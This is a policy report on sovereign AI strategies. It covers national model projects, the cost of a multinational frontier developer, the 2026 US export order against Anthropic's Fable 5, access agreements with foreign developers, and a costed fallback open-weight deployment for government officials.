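Falcon came closest to the frontier, but its developer, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, followed the 180-billion-parameter model with much smaller ones. The largest of these released by mid-2025 had 34 billion parameters. Another Emirati model, K2 Think, began as an adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen. Adapting a foreign model is far cheaper than building one from the start, and is sensible if the aim is a useful product, but it gives a country less practice in building its own.

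South Korea chose the more expensive route of building models from scratch. Its government asked five teams to do this and set a goal of at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, partly because Naver had used a trained image-processing component from Qwen. That month, LG AI Research's K-EXAONE scored 32 on the general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while GPT-5.2 scored 50. K-EXAONE looked much better on the tests LG chose, so the government needs to name the tests in advance for the 95% goal to be meaningful.

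### Judging them by their own aims

Most of the other projects never aimed to overtake OpenAI, so it would be unfair to judge them by that standard. The EU-backed OpenEuroLLM project, for example, has a budget of €37.4 million for about twenty organisations over three years. That is less than 1% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

National models most commonly aim to serve local languages. The best evidence of success would come from native speakers who compare answers to ordinary tasks, such as explaining a benefits letter, without knowing which model wrote them. The comparison should include the best foreign models, since a general model may be better even in a language that its developer neglected. A national model could also succeed by being nearly as good but much cheaper to run, or small enough to work on a phone where the internet is unreliable.

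Openness is easier to check. Most "open" models come without their training data, but the Swiss consortium released its weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla. Researchers can look up whether the Swiss model saw a particular book or test question during training, which they can't do with Kimi or GLM. The project succeeds on openness if outsiders use the data to find errors, study how models learn or build something better. Downloads are weak evidence of such use, because many people download a model once and never use it.

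The skills researchers gain are harder to measure, but they may be the most lasting result. Few people use BLOOM today, but at least two of the more than a thousand researchers who took part, Teven Le Scao and Lucile Saulnier, later joined Mistral, now the leading European developer. A government could record how many of the people it trains still build or test models five years later, and how many do so in the country. If nearly all of them have left to work for American companies, the programme has mostly subsidised those companies.

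For each of these aims, the government should also ask what else the money could have bought. India's $12 million in subsidised computing could instead have paid to adapt an existing open-weight model to Indian languages and test it with thousands of users. If the adapted model would have served people better, the case for training from scratch depends on the skills and independence India gained.

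## What would a government need to build a frontier developer, or to take one over?

Several governments have paid for AI models, but none has given a project the budget of a frontier developer. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimated the cost of such a project in June 2026, days after an American export order had cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) puts it at roughly $500 billion over four years, shared by a coalition of democracies.

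Leicht doubts that middle powers should try it. He would rather they made deals for access to American models. He invites readers to treat his design either as a plan or as proof that such a plan is hopeless.

### The $500 billion design

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275 to 300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
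| Buying existing AI companies in the member countries | $25 billion |
| Rented compute and public supercomputers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | $486 to 511 billion |

The compute would consist of about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, this would cost $190 billion to $228 billion. Leicht's estimate is about 30% to 45% higher because the project would have to pay extra for experienced builders, make its data centres fairly secure, and buy chips in a market where the largest customers already have contracts. The premium seems reasonable, since Anthropic's recent deals worked out at about $45 billion per gigawatt even with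 backing from Google and Broadcom.

It is less clear that 6 gigawatts would be enough. Leicht assumes that the project needs about as much compute as one American developer has already scheduled, since it would have few customers to serve at first. But OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was more than 10 gigawatts. The $3 billion energy budget also looks low, since Epoch AI's figures imply running costs of about $5 billion a year once all the data centres are open. Leicht says his numbers could be off by a lot and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude.

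The staff budget pays for about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical staff. The 3,000 would cost $40 billion, or more than $3 million per person per year. American developers pay partly in shares that may rise sharply in value, and a public project would have to match that in cash. It would also have to compensate recruits for shares they lose by leaving, which Leicht expects to cost another $10 billion. He wants most of the staff to come from the leading developers because these recruits would bring unpublished methods. He calls this a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage, and expects it to get harder as developers share fewer secrets with their own employees.

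The project would be organised like a private company, with founders who decide what to train. Each member government would appoint a senior politician with a small expert team to help the government and the project understand each other. These teams would have no say in technical work. Leicht compares the ownership to that of Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Taxpayers would carry the early risk and own the developer, and governments could later sell some of the shares. A member that left early would lose what it had paid in, which would give members a reason to stay.

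Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would join, because they depend on the United States for their security. He expects the first model to come soon after the first data centres open and to be a few months behind the frontier. If all goes well, he expects a frontier model about two years after the project's launch.

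In a later interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimated that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the project's cost, so a coalition that started now would need around $600 billion.

Leicht also argues that a cheaper version would be pointless, because a developer several months behind couldn't replace the best American models if the United States withheld them, and importing them would cost less if it didn't. But an export order may last only weeks or cover only the newest model, and a tax office could keep working with an older one. Leicht accepts that developers behind the frontier have such uses, and would support them through ordinary economic policy rather than a grand project. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on sovereign AI (AI that a state can develop, run or control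 without another state's permission), but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

### A cheaper coalition

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several Oxford University researchers, are much more hopeful. They want countries with real AI skills but too little scale, which they call "bridge powers", to pool compute, researchers and data. They warn that time to join the frontier is running out, but they don't propose a list of members, a total budget or a starting date.

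They project that the largest training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the largest single cluster of chips $20.6 billion. Leicht's compute bill is about fourteen times the price of that cluster, mainly because he also counts experiments, AI agents for the staff and several years of growth. If final runs take 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending, as they did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, a developer that does one $6.6 billion run a year needs $29 billion to $66 billion a year for R&D compute. Over four years, that adds up to $115 billion to $264 billion, which is much closer to Leicht's bill.

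Their main disagreement is whether better methods can replace compute. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier with much less money, and suggest that a coalition could focus on reasoning and reliability. Leicht replies that if a better method exists, a developer with more chips and researchers will probably find it first. DeepSeek's record supports both views, since the leading developers could use its cheaper methods too.

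Abecassis and colleagues also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But many of them may work for American companies, and a coalition would have to persuade those people to leave. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a project that failed to reach the frontier would leave behind trained people, good data and useful data centres.

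Another design would include the United States. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together through an American-led public-private partnership. This would largely solve the problem of getting chips and make it unlikely that Washington would sabotage the project. It would be less useful to a country that mainly fears being cut off by Washington.

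### What governments are building

Europe's largest plan is for up to seven "gigafactories", which are big data centres for AI. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they would cost about €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. That is about $34 billion, or 7% of Leicht's budget. Four sites must have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together they would have at least 600,000 chips, a fifth of what Leicht wants, under the control of seven separate operators.

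Most of the public money is uncertain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU has committed only €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's budget after 2027. The sites will also take time to open. According to Agence Europe, EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and each site must start operating within 18 months of signing its contract. A site that signs in mid-2027 could therefore open as late as the end of 2028. It needs only about 25,000 chips at first.

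Governments will promise to buy computing time from these sites but won't run them. The EU's share of these purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. The operators will sell the rest of the capacity, and their largest customers may be American cloud companies, whose services at the sites need not meet the EU's sovereignty conditions. The chips will mostly be American too. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The programme gives European developers somewhere to train models but does not create a developer.

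The public machines already running are much smaller. JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 chips of roughly the H100's speed, equal to 1.4% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. It still ranks fifth in the world on the November TOP500 list, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). That list ranks supercomputers on a scientific calculation, and most AI companies don't enter their machines. France's Alice Recoque, which Abecassis and colleagues expected in 2026, is now due in 2027.

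Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in July 2025 with 5,448 chips, and plans to have about twenty times as much public AI compute by 2030. That would be about 110,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than xAI had in 2025. In 2024, Canada set aside C$2 billion for AI compute, half of it for public machines. At the typical cost given by Epoch AI, the whole sum would pay for less than 4% of a one-gigawatt data centre.

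The American government has more compute but is using it for scientific research. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which ordered the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to speed up discoveries. The department had already announced two machines at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Equinox, due in the first half of 2026, was to have 10,000 Blackwell chips, and Solstice, due later, was to have 100,000. Together they would have about 15% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The department works with frontier developers rather than competing with them, so even the richest host country has chosen to use companies' models for its science.

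### Limits other than money

Europe's call for bids shows how budgets and procurement can slow a public project. EuroHPC opened the call on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids by October is weak evidence of a lack of interest among investors, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. In November EuroHPC extended the deadline for the four smaller sites again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time to complete their national budgets. For technical reasons, everyone who had already drafted or submitted a bid had to enter it again.

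Anthropic, by contrast, got its first capacity from SpaceX in the month it signed the deal. Governments can't move that fast, because the procurement rules that stop officials from favouring friends and wasting taxes also slow down honest officials. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that the head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce named bureaucracy as German investors' main concern about Portugal's bid.

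Pay is another limit. The general pay scale for American federal employees stops just below $200,000, while junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000. A state-owned company can pay more, but ministers would have to defend paying each founder hundreds of millions of dollars and spending billions on failed experiments. An auditor may find it hard to tell a useful failure from waste.

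States have overcome some of these limits before. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in about three years and cost around $2 billion at the time. The government hid the spending from most of Congress, hired companies such as DuPont to build and run plants, and funded several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. In the summer of 1944, the Los Alamos laboratory abandoned its design for a gun-type plutonium bomb and reorganised around another. The government tolerated such failures, but the country was at war, and private companies weren't offering the physicists millions of dollars to leave.

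Apollo did something similar in peacetime and in public. NASA, the American space agency, gave most of the work to contractors and kept its political support after a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967. Both projects cost about 0.4% of American GDP in their most expensive year. Leicht's project would cost about 0.5% of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia in an average year, so its size is not unheard of. But Apollo had a fixed goal, and NASA's budget began to fall three years before the first landing. A frontier developer that lost funding as its first good model appeared would soon fall behind again.

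Airbus is the best precedent for a joint project losing a partner. Britain's government pulled out in 1969, before France and Germany formally founded the company, but a British manufacturer kept making the wings, and Britain rejoined ten years later. Airbus survived years of weak sales and overtook Boeing in deliveries in 2003. It had time to build up sales because airlines buy the same type of aircraft for decades. A frontier model loses most of its market within a year, so an AI project would have much less time to recover from a partner's departure.

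The first Airbus also flew with American engines, and the United States fought European subsidies mainly through trade disputes. AI chips give Washington an easier way to stop a rival, since it can forbid Nvidia to sell them. Leicht proposes that the coalition respond by threatening the American chip industry's own supplies. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. If the threat to withhold these were credible, Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby Washington to keep allowing sales to the coalition.

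The threat might work, but only if every member supported it, and the United States could weaken that support by offering each of them a separate deal. Making the threat would also leave middle powers with less leverage to secure access to American models. The project would need those models too, because its researchers would depend on foreign coding agents until they had built their own. Leicht notes that Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones.

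### Taking over an existing developer

A host country could take over an existing developer instead of building one. In September 2026 Trump ruled out nationalising the leading American AI companies but said he might take shares in them, as the government did when it bought 10% of the chipmaker Intel. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that OpenAI had reportedly offered the government 5% in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake. According to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted all the leading companies to give 5% to American sovereign funds. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half.

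At OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion and a 50% stake $426 billion. A 5% stake would give the public a share of the profits but little control. A 50% stake could also give it control, as long as the founders had no special voting rights. A government can also hold a "golden share", which lets it veto particular decisions even if it owns little of the company. A foreign state could buy ordinary shares too, but they would not protect it from an American export order, which the company would still have to obey.

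The US government can influence developers without owning them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put orders for national defence ahead of other orders, and lets the government demand information from them. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests. The act does not authorise the government to seize a company. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. If Congress did authorise a takeover, the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners fairly.

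The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* therefore argues that "soft nationalisation" is more likely. The government would first require information from developers, then attach conditions to training and release, and then bring developers into classified work with priority access to chips and power. The companies would stay private but operate much like weapons makers. The article predicts outright nationalisation only after a crisis, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a dangerous model that officials learned about too late. The order against Fable 5 supports this view, since the government stopped the model's sale without owning any shares in its developer.

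China has even less need to nationalise. The Cairo Review describes how Beijing can steer private developers through registration rules, data laws, state customers and the allocation of compute. A takeover might drive away the researchers and slow the work that made the companies valuable.

If the American government took over Anthropic, it would get Claude's weights, the training code, the software that spreads work across different chips, and the records of past experiments. It would get very little physical equipment, because Anthropic rents nearly all its compute. It would also take on $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, though suppliers could end some of them. The government might use the Defense Production Act to keep the chips available.

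The government has no similar power over the staff. Researchers could resign and join Google or Meta, and those who stay for their shares would have less reason to stay once the state owned the company. The government would still have a frontier model, but within months it would need a better one. Google DeepMind would be even harder to take over, because it belongs to a much larger company and shares Google's chips and data centres.

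A takeover could become more attractive as AI does more of the research. If Claude came to lead nearly all of Anthropic's R&D, up from about a quarter in August 2026, a government that held the weights and enough chips could continue the research without most of the staff. Who controlled the company would also matter much more.

### The case for public AI and its critics

Supporters of public AI compare it to roads and power grids, which companies share instead of each building their own. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a shared public model would let local companies concentrate on adapting it to particular industries. They add that citizens cannot opt out of public services, so if a state runs its tax or health services on a foreign model, everyone risks losing access to it. If several countries owned a model together, it would be harder for any one of them to withhold it.

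Taylor and Tan (2025) see Apertus, the Swiss open model, as a first step. Public and private computing centres in countries including Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia have shared the work of making it freely available. This shows that institutions in different countries can run a model together. Developing a frontier model together would be much harder, because each institution would have to contribute far more and they would have to agree on what to train.

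The fullest case against state ownership is *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. The institute expects officials to favour well-connected companies, protect them from newcomers and press them to change their models' output. It points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with a similar stake in a developer could try to influence how the developer's model answers questions about an election. R Street would rather deal with AI's harms and profits through general taxes and laws.

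These arguments are strongest against a government that owns part of the leading companies and also regulates them. An optional public model leaves private competition in place, and open weights and data would make political interference easier to detect. But a frontier project might not stay optional. Leicht says the coalition may have to protect its developer from American competition until it has enough customers. Companies in member countries would then have to pay more for American models or use the developer's worse one, and the developer would have less reason to improve.

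Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* falls between Leicht and the supporters of smaller national projects. Five American technology companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, and Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because much of that money pays for serving customers and business other than AI. Brookings also doubts that scattered national projects worth a few billion dollars each will change much. It recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security, reliability and legal control matter more than cost.

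## How can a country secure access to models built abroad?

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

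Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify flaws in software. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Anthropic replies in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in its tests, much weaker models found the same flaws, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7.

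Access came back in stages. On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. These were over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working out with the government when its foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

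Foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's best models for nearly three weeks, but they could still use its older models and those of its competitors. A ministry that had built everything around Fable 5 would have stopped work during that time, while one whose software could switch models would have kept working with a worse one.

The next order could be harder on foreigners. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship. If the company can tell which users are foreign, it can cut off only them, and American customers will have less reason to complain.

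### Was using a model an export?

American export law mainly covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country. It also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chip technology to China. None of those letters was as broad as the Anthropic directive.

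According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on two powers. The first lets it set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and the second lets it require a licence when an export might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about military intelligence use. But the department had never before used the second power to require a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians and Japanese.

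The bigger novelty was to treat the use of a model as an export. When someone in Ottawa asks Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the model's weights stay on machines that Anthropic controls. The department had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

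Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply. Distillation lets users copy some of a model's abilities, so giving them access could amount to handing over the technology. But under export law, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Individual answers might also count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. That argument would better support blocking dangerous answers than blocking harmless questions about tax or grammar. Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, but that the government would have had to show Anthropic's safeguards were too weak.

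No court decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a statement from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He also said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A foreign government should therefore plan for another order. Even a strong legal challenge would probably take longer than the interruption, and the next order would be harder to challenge if the House bill became law.

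### Three risks and their remedies

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI. The supplier can raise its prices or offer a worse product, it can ration supply, or someone can cut the country off altogether. The paper compares the exporters in these cases to a predatory software company, the oil cartel OPEC and Russia, respectively. The distinction is useful because a country can easily pay for protection against one risk and remain exposed to another.

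| Risk | Main remedy | Where the remedy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rising prices or a worse product | Several suppliers, and software that can switch between them | All the suppliers may be under the same government |
| Rationed supply | Reserved chips, preferably some at home | The developer still controls a closed model |
| A cut-off | An open-weight model on secure domestic hardware | The model is weaker than the one it replaces |

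A tax office can make it possible to switch models by sending its requests through a small program of its own, which passes them to whichever model the office has chosen. It should keep its documents and records outside the supplier's product, and keep a set of typical tasks with known good answers to test each replacement. Different models need different instructions, so even a switch that requires little programming can cause errors in thousands of letters. The office can find these problems before an emergency by moving all its work to a second supplier for one day every few months.

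A developer may ration access without any hostility, because chips are scarce and it may prefer to use them for its next training run or for customers at home. Leicht points out that a country can't stockpile AI as it stockpiles oil, because each answer needs computing at that moment. Chips in the country help only if its own users have first claim on them, since a data centre that serves the whole continent could be full of other users' work when a local hospital needs it.

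Developers also restrict access for safety reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic expected to give British banks an early version of Mythos within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). The EU waited much longer. Finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access for weeks after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems their banks used, according to The Next Web. Anthropic did not agree to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access until the end of May. The June order then barred defenders in partner countries from using Mythos 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

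Using several American developers gives a country little protection against US government restrictions. While Anthropic's models were unavailable, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Access to a closed American model running in a European data centre might also be restricted, because licence rules can cover transfers within a foreign country.

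### What an access agreement should specify

A government that buys ordinary subscriptions accepts the terms the developer offers everyone, and young companies change their terms often. Leicht recommends a national framework agreement instead. The government would negotiate its own supply and set minimum conditions that companies and hospitals in the country could use in their contracts. The agreement should settle at least the following points.

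| Term | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Capacity | Requests and tokens per second in the busiest hour, and the longest acceptable wait |
| Priority | Whose service the developer cuts first when chips run short |
| Notice | Months of warning before price rises or withdrawals, and immediate warning of any government order |
| Data | Where requests go, how long the developer keeps them, and whether it may train on them |
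| Versions | How long each version stays available unchanged, and how soon new ones arrive |
| Exit | Return of records in a usable format, help with the move, and refunds of prepaid fees |

A daily allowance isn't enough, because officials mostly work the same hours and so use the models at the same time. A country can save money by accepting lower priority for some uses. If hospitals and emergency services need a fifth of its capacity, the country could pay for a firm guarantee on that fifth and let the developer slow down the rest in a shortage.

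A country needs to pay attention to model versions because a developer can change how a service behaves without replacing the model. To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic added a filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often than before during ordinary programming, and sends them to the older Opus 4.8. A ministry that had tested Fable 5 in early June would have needed to test it again in July. Ministries should have the right to advance notice of such changes where possible, but giving notice shouldn't delay the fix for a dangerous fault by months.

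No contract with Anthropic or OpenAI can overrule American law. If the American government orders a developer to cut off foreign customers, a contract can require the developer to tell them at once, refund their money and help them move to another model, but it can't guarantee that the service will continue. A country that wants the service to continue must talk to the American government. It could ask in advance for an exemption for named hospitals, power companies and cyber defenders, similar to the one that trusted partners and their foreign employees got on 26 June. The government could still revoke the exemption, but officials would have a list to work from and would not have to decide in a hurry which foreigners to trust.

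### What governments have agreed so far

Real agreements are usually looser than this. Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Both cover the use of AI in public services and cooperation on safety, and OpenAI's also covers possible investment in data centres. Neither is legally binding. They give British officials contacts at the companies, which may have helped the banks in April 2026, but they do not give Britain a right to any amount of computing.

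In September 2025 the software company SAP and OpenAI announced a service for the German public sector, to run in data centres of SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud, which SAP planned to expand to 4,000 AI chips. The arrangement deals well with data handling and gives some protection against rationing. But the models are OpenAI's and Delos uses Microsoft's cloud technology, so Germany would depend on two American companies and the US government.

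The United Arab Emirates chose to host computing on a large scale. Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, is a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, but the chips need American export licences. Leicht finds most of OpenAI's national Stargate projects too limited to supply a whole economy. He would combine such projects with wider investment by cloud companies and remote access to models hosted abroad. He thinks the Tech Prosperity Deal, which Britain and the United States signed in September 2025, perhaps came closest to this combination. That deal has since stalled, which shows that governments' disputes over other matters can disrupt such agreements.

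In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for a dollar for the first year. Few other countries could expect such an offer, and an agency that took it and got used to the product would be in a weak position to bargain when the year ended. A buyer should therefore negotiate the price for later years before it moves its work to the model.

### A fallback for 100,000 officials

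Suppose a government wants to keep an open-weight model ready for 100,000 officials in case it loses the foreign services. The number of servers it needs is

servers = requests per second × (tokens read ÷ reading speed + tokens written ÷ writing speed)

where the tokens are those in an average request, and the speeds are those of one server.

Suppose each official makes 20 requests a day. An average request gives the model 3,000 tokens to read, about four or five pages, and gets an answer of 1,000 tokens, including any reasoning. If a fifth of the day's 2 million requests come in the busiest hour, the system must handle 111 a second.

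DeepSeek published measurements from a day of running its V3 and R1 models for the public in early 2025. A server with eight H800 chips processed 73,700 input tokens a second or generated 14,800 output tokens a second. The officials would therefore need 4.5 servers for input and 7.5 for output, or 12 in all.

That would be too few in practice. More than half the text counted in DeepSeek's reading speed was text that the system had recently processed and didn't have to process again. Officials' requests may contain less repeated text. A public team would also be less practised, and machines break down. The table therefore assumes half of DeepSeek's speeds and a full set of equipment at each of two sites, in case of a fire or an attack.

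Its last column adds 10,000 officials who also use AI agents for long tasks such as programming. Agents reread their material many times, so each of these officials is assumed to use another 5 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens a day.

| | Questions and answers only | With agents for 10,000 officials |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read per day | 6 billion | 56 billion |
| Tokens written per day | 2 billion | 4 billion |
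| Servers at DeepSeek's speeds | 12 | 57 |
| Servers per site at half those speeds | 25 | 115 |
| Chips at two sites | 400 | 1,840 |
| Price at $40,000 per chip, with server and network | $16 million | $74 million |

Usage by a tenth of the staff more than quadruples the bill, so a government should find out how its officials work before it orders chips. The number of chips also depends on the model. One that uses twice as many parameters per token needs roughly twice as many chips.

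Either version is tiny compared with a frontier developer's data centres. Even the larger one needs about a third as many chips as Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol. A country with such a machine could normally let researchers use it, with rules that let officials take over part of it in an emergency.

Small countries' costs don't fall in proportion to their size. DeepSeek reached its speeds by spreading the model over groups of 4 servers for reading prompts and 18 for writing answers. A site with 25 servers has just enough for one group of each. A state with 10,000 officials can't get the same efficiency from three servers, but it could choose a smaller model or share a site with its neighbours.

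Suppose the cheaper version costs $9 million a year, with $4 million a year for chips that last four years and $5 million a year for staff, electricity and buildings. If 100,000 officials cost $8 billion a year and AI makes them 5% more productive, losing it costs about $1.6 million per working day. The June interruption lasted 12 working days, so it would have cost $19 million. A fallback that recovered half of this would have saved slightly more than its yearly cost. But if the officials could have switched to another foreign model, the fallback would have saved almost nothing.

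A backup open-weight model makes most sense for work that can't wait, such as paying benefits or helping emergency doctors, and for a cut-off that affects every foreign supplier. The weights must already be on the machines, with staff who can run them without outside help. Officials also need to practise with the backup, which will be some months behind the model they know. Open-weight models may not be good enough for a cyber-defence agency that needs complete results on the hardest problems.

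Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the fallback also depends partly on decisions in China. Nobody abroad can switch off a copy already on the government's own machines, but developers may not publish the next model.

A cautious government would therefore save copies of the best open-weight models now, along with the software that runs them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, takes up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The government should also keep a model from Mistral or another non-Chinese developer, even if somewhat weaker, in case it later finds a problem that makes the Chinese model unsuitable for handling tax records.

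### Which strategy?

The June order revived calls for sovereign AI in Europe. Fortune (2026) reports that officials there want their countries to control the models, the computing and the data. People who use the term often disagree about how much control they need. Running a downloaded model on German chips gives Germany control over daily service, but doesn't enable it to make a better model. Developing the model at home would give it that ability, but would cost far more.

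Leicht favours importing from several suppliers. He argues that firms with worse AI will lose business to foreign competitors, and that cyberattacks and well-written legal challenges may overwhelm a state with worse AI. He also warns that ministers who have paid for a national developer that stays behind the frontier are tempted to put off import deals, in the belief that a domestic model is coming, and to make officials use the domestic product. His example is French civil servants who struggle with the state's video-call software and then telephone instead.

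These are good objections to making everyone use a national model every day, but they are much weaker against a fallback that officials use only for exercises and emergencies. Leicht himself supports secure domestic hardware for national security and suggests that European allies might keep Mistral going as a shared reserve.

Whether a country needs a developer as well as a stored model depends on how long companies keep publishing good weights. If they continue, $16 million to $74 million of chips and an occasional download will be enough. If they stop, the stored model will fall further behind every month, and a shared developer becomes easier to justify. Nobody can be sure which will happen, but governments can buy the hardware first and decide about the developer later, since they would need the hardware in either case.

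Close alignment with one power doesn't guarantee access to its models. Leicht thinks America should remain the preferred partner for most countries, and friendly relations can bring earlier access and more chips. But the June order made no exception for allies. It applied to Canada and Britain as well as China, and the first exemptions went to organisations in the United States. An ally is more likely to get such an order reversed than to be exempted from it. Relying only on China would carry similar risks, and a country that did so might lose access to the best models.

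Some countries could deter a cut-off by threatening to harm the country that orders it. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, and within weeks Washington had agreed to ease some of its own measures in return for a suspension. China had this leverage because it refines most of the world's supply. The Netherlands and South Korea have something comparable in chipmaking, but most countries with a mine or cheap electricity don't, since buyers can go elsewhere. Threats also work slowly, and in the meantime officials still lack the model for work such as answering letters. This leverage is most useful before any cut-off, when a country is negotiating for capacity and priority.

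Estonia and Malawi would have little to threaten anyone with. Estonia could join an agreement negotiated by the EU and share a fallback site with Latvia and Lithuania. For Malawi, where electricity is unreliable, a small open-weight model that runs on a few local machines may be more useful than a promise of priority at a data centre it can't always reach.

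## How can a government bring AI into public services and regulated professions?

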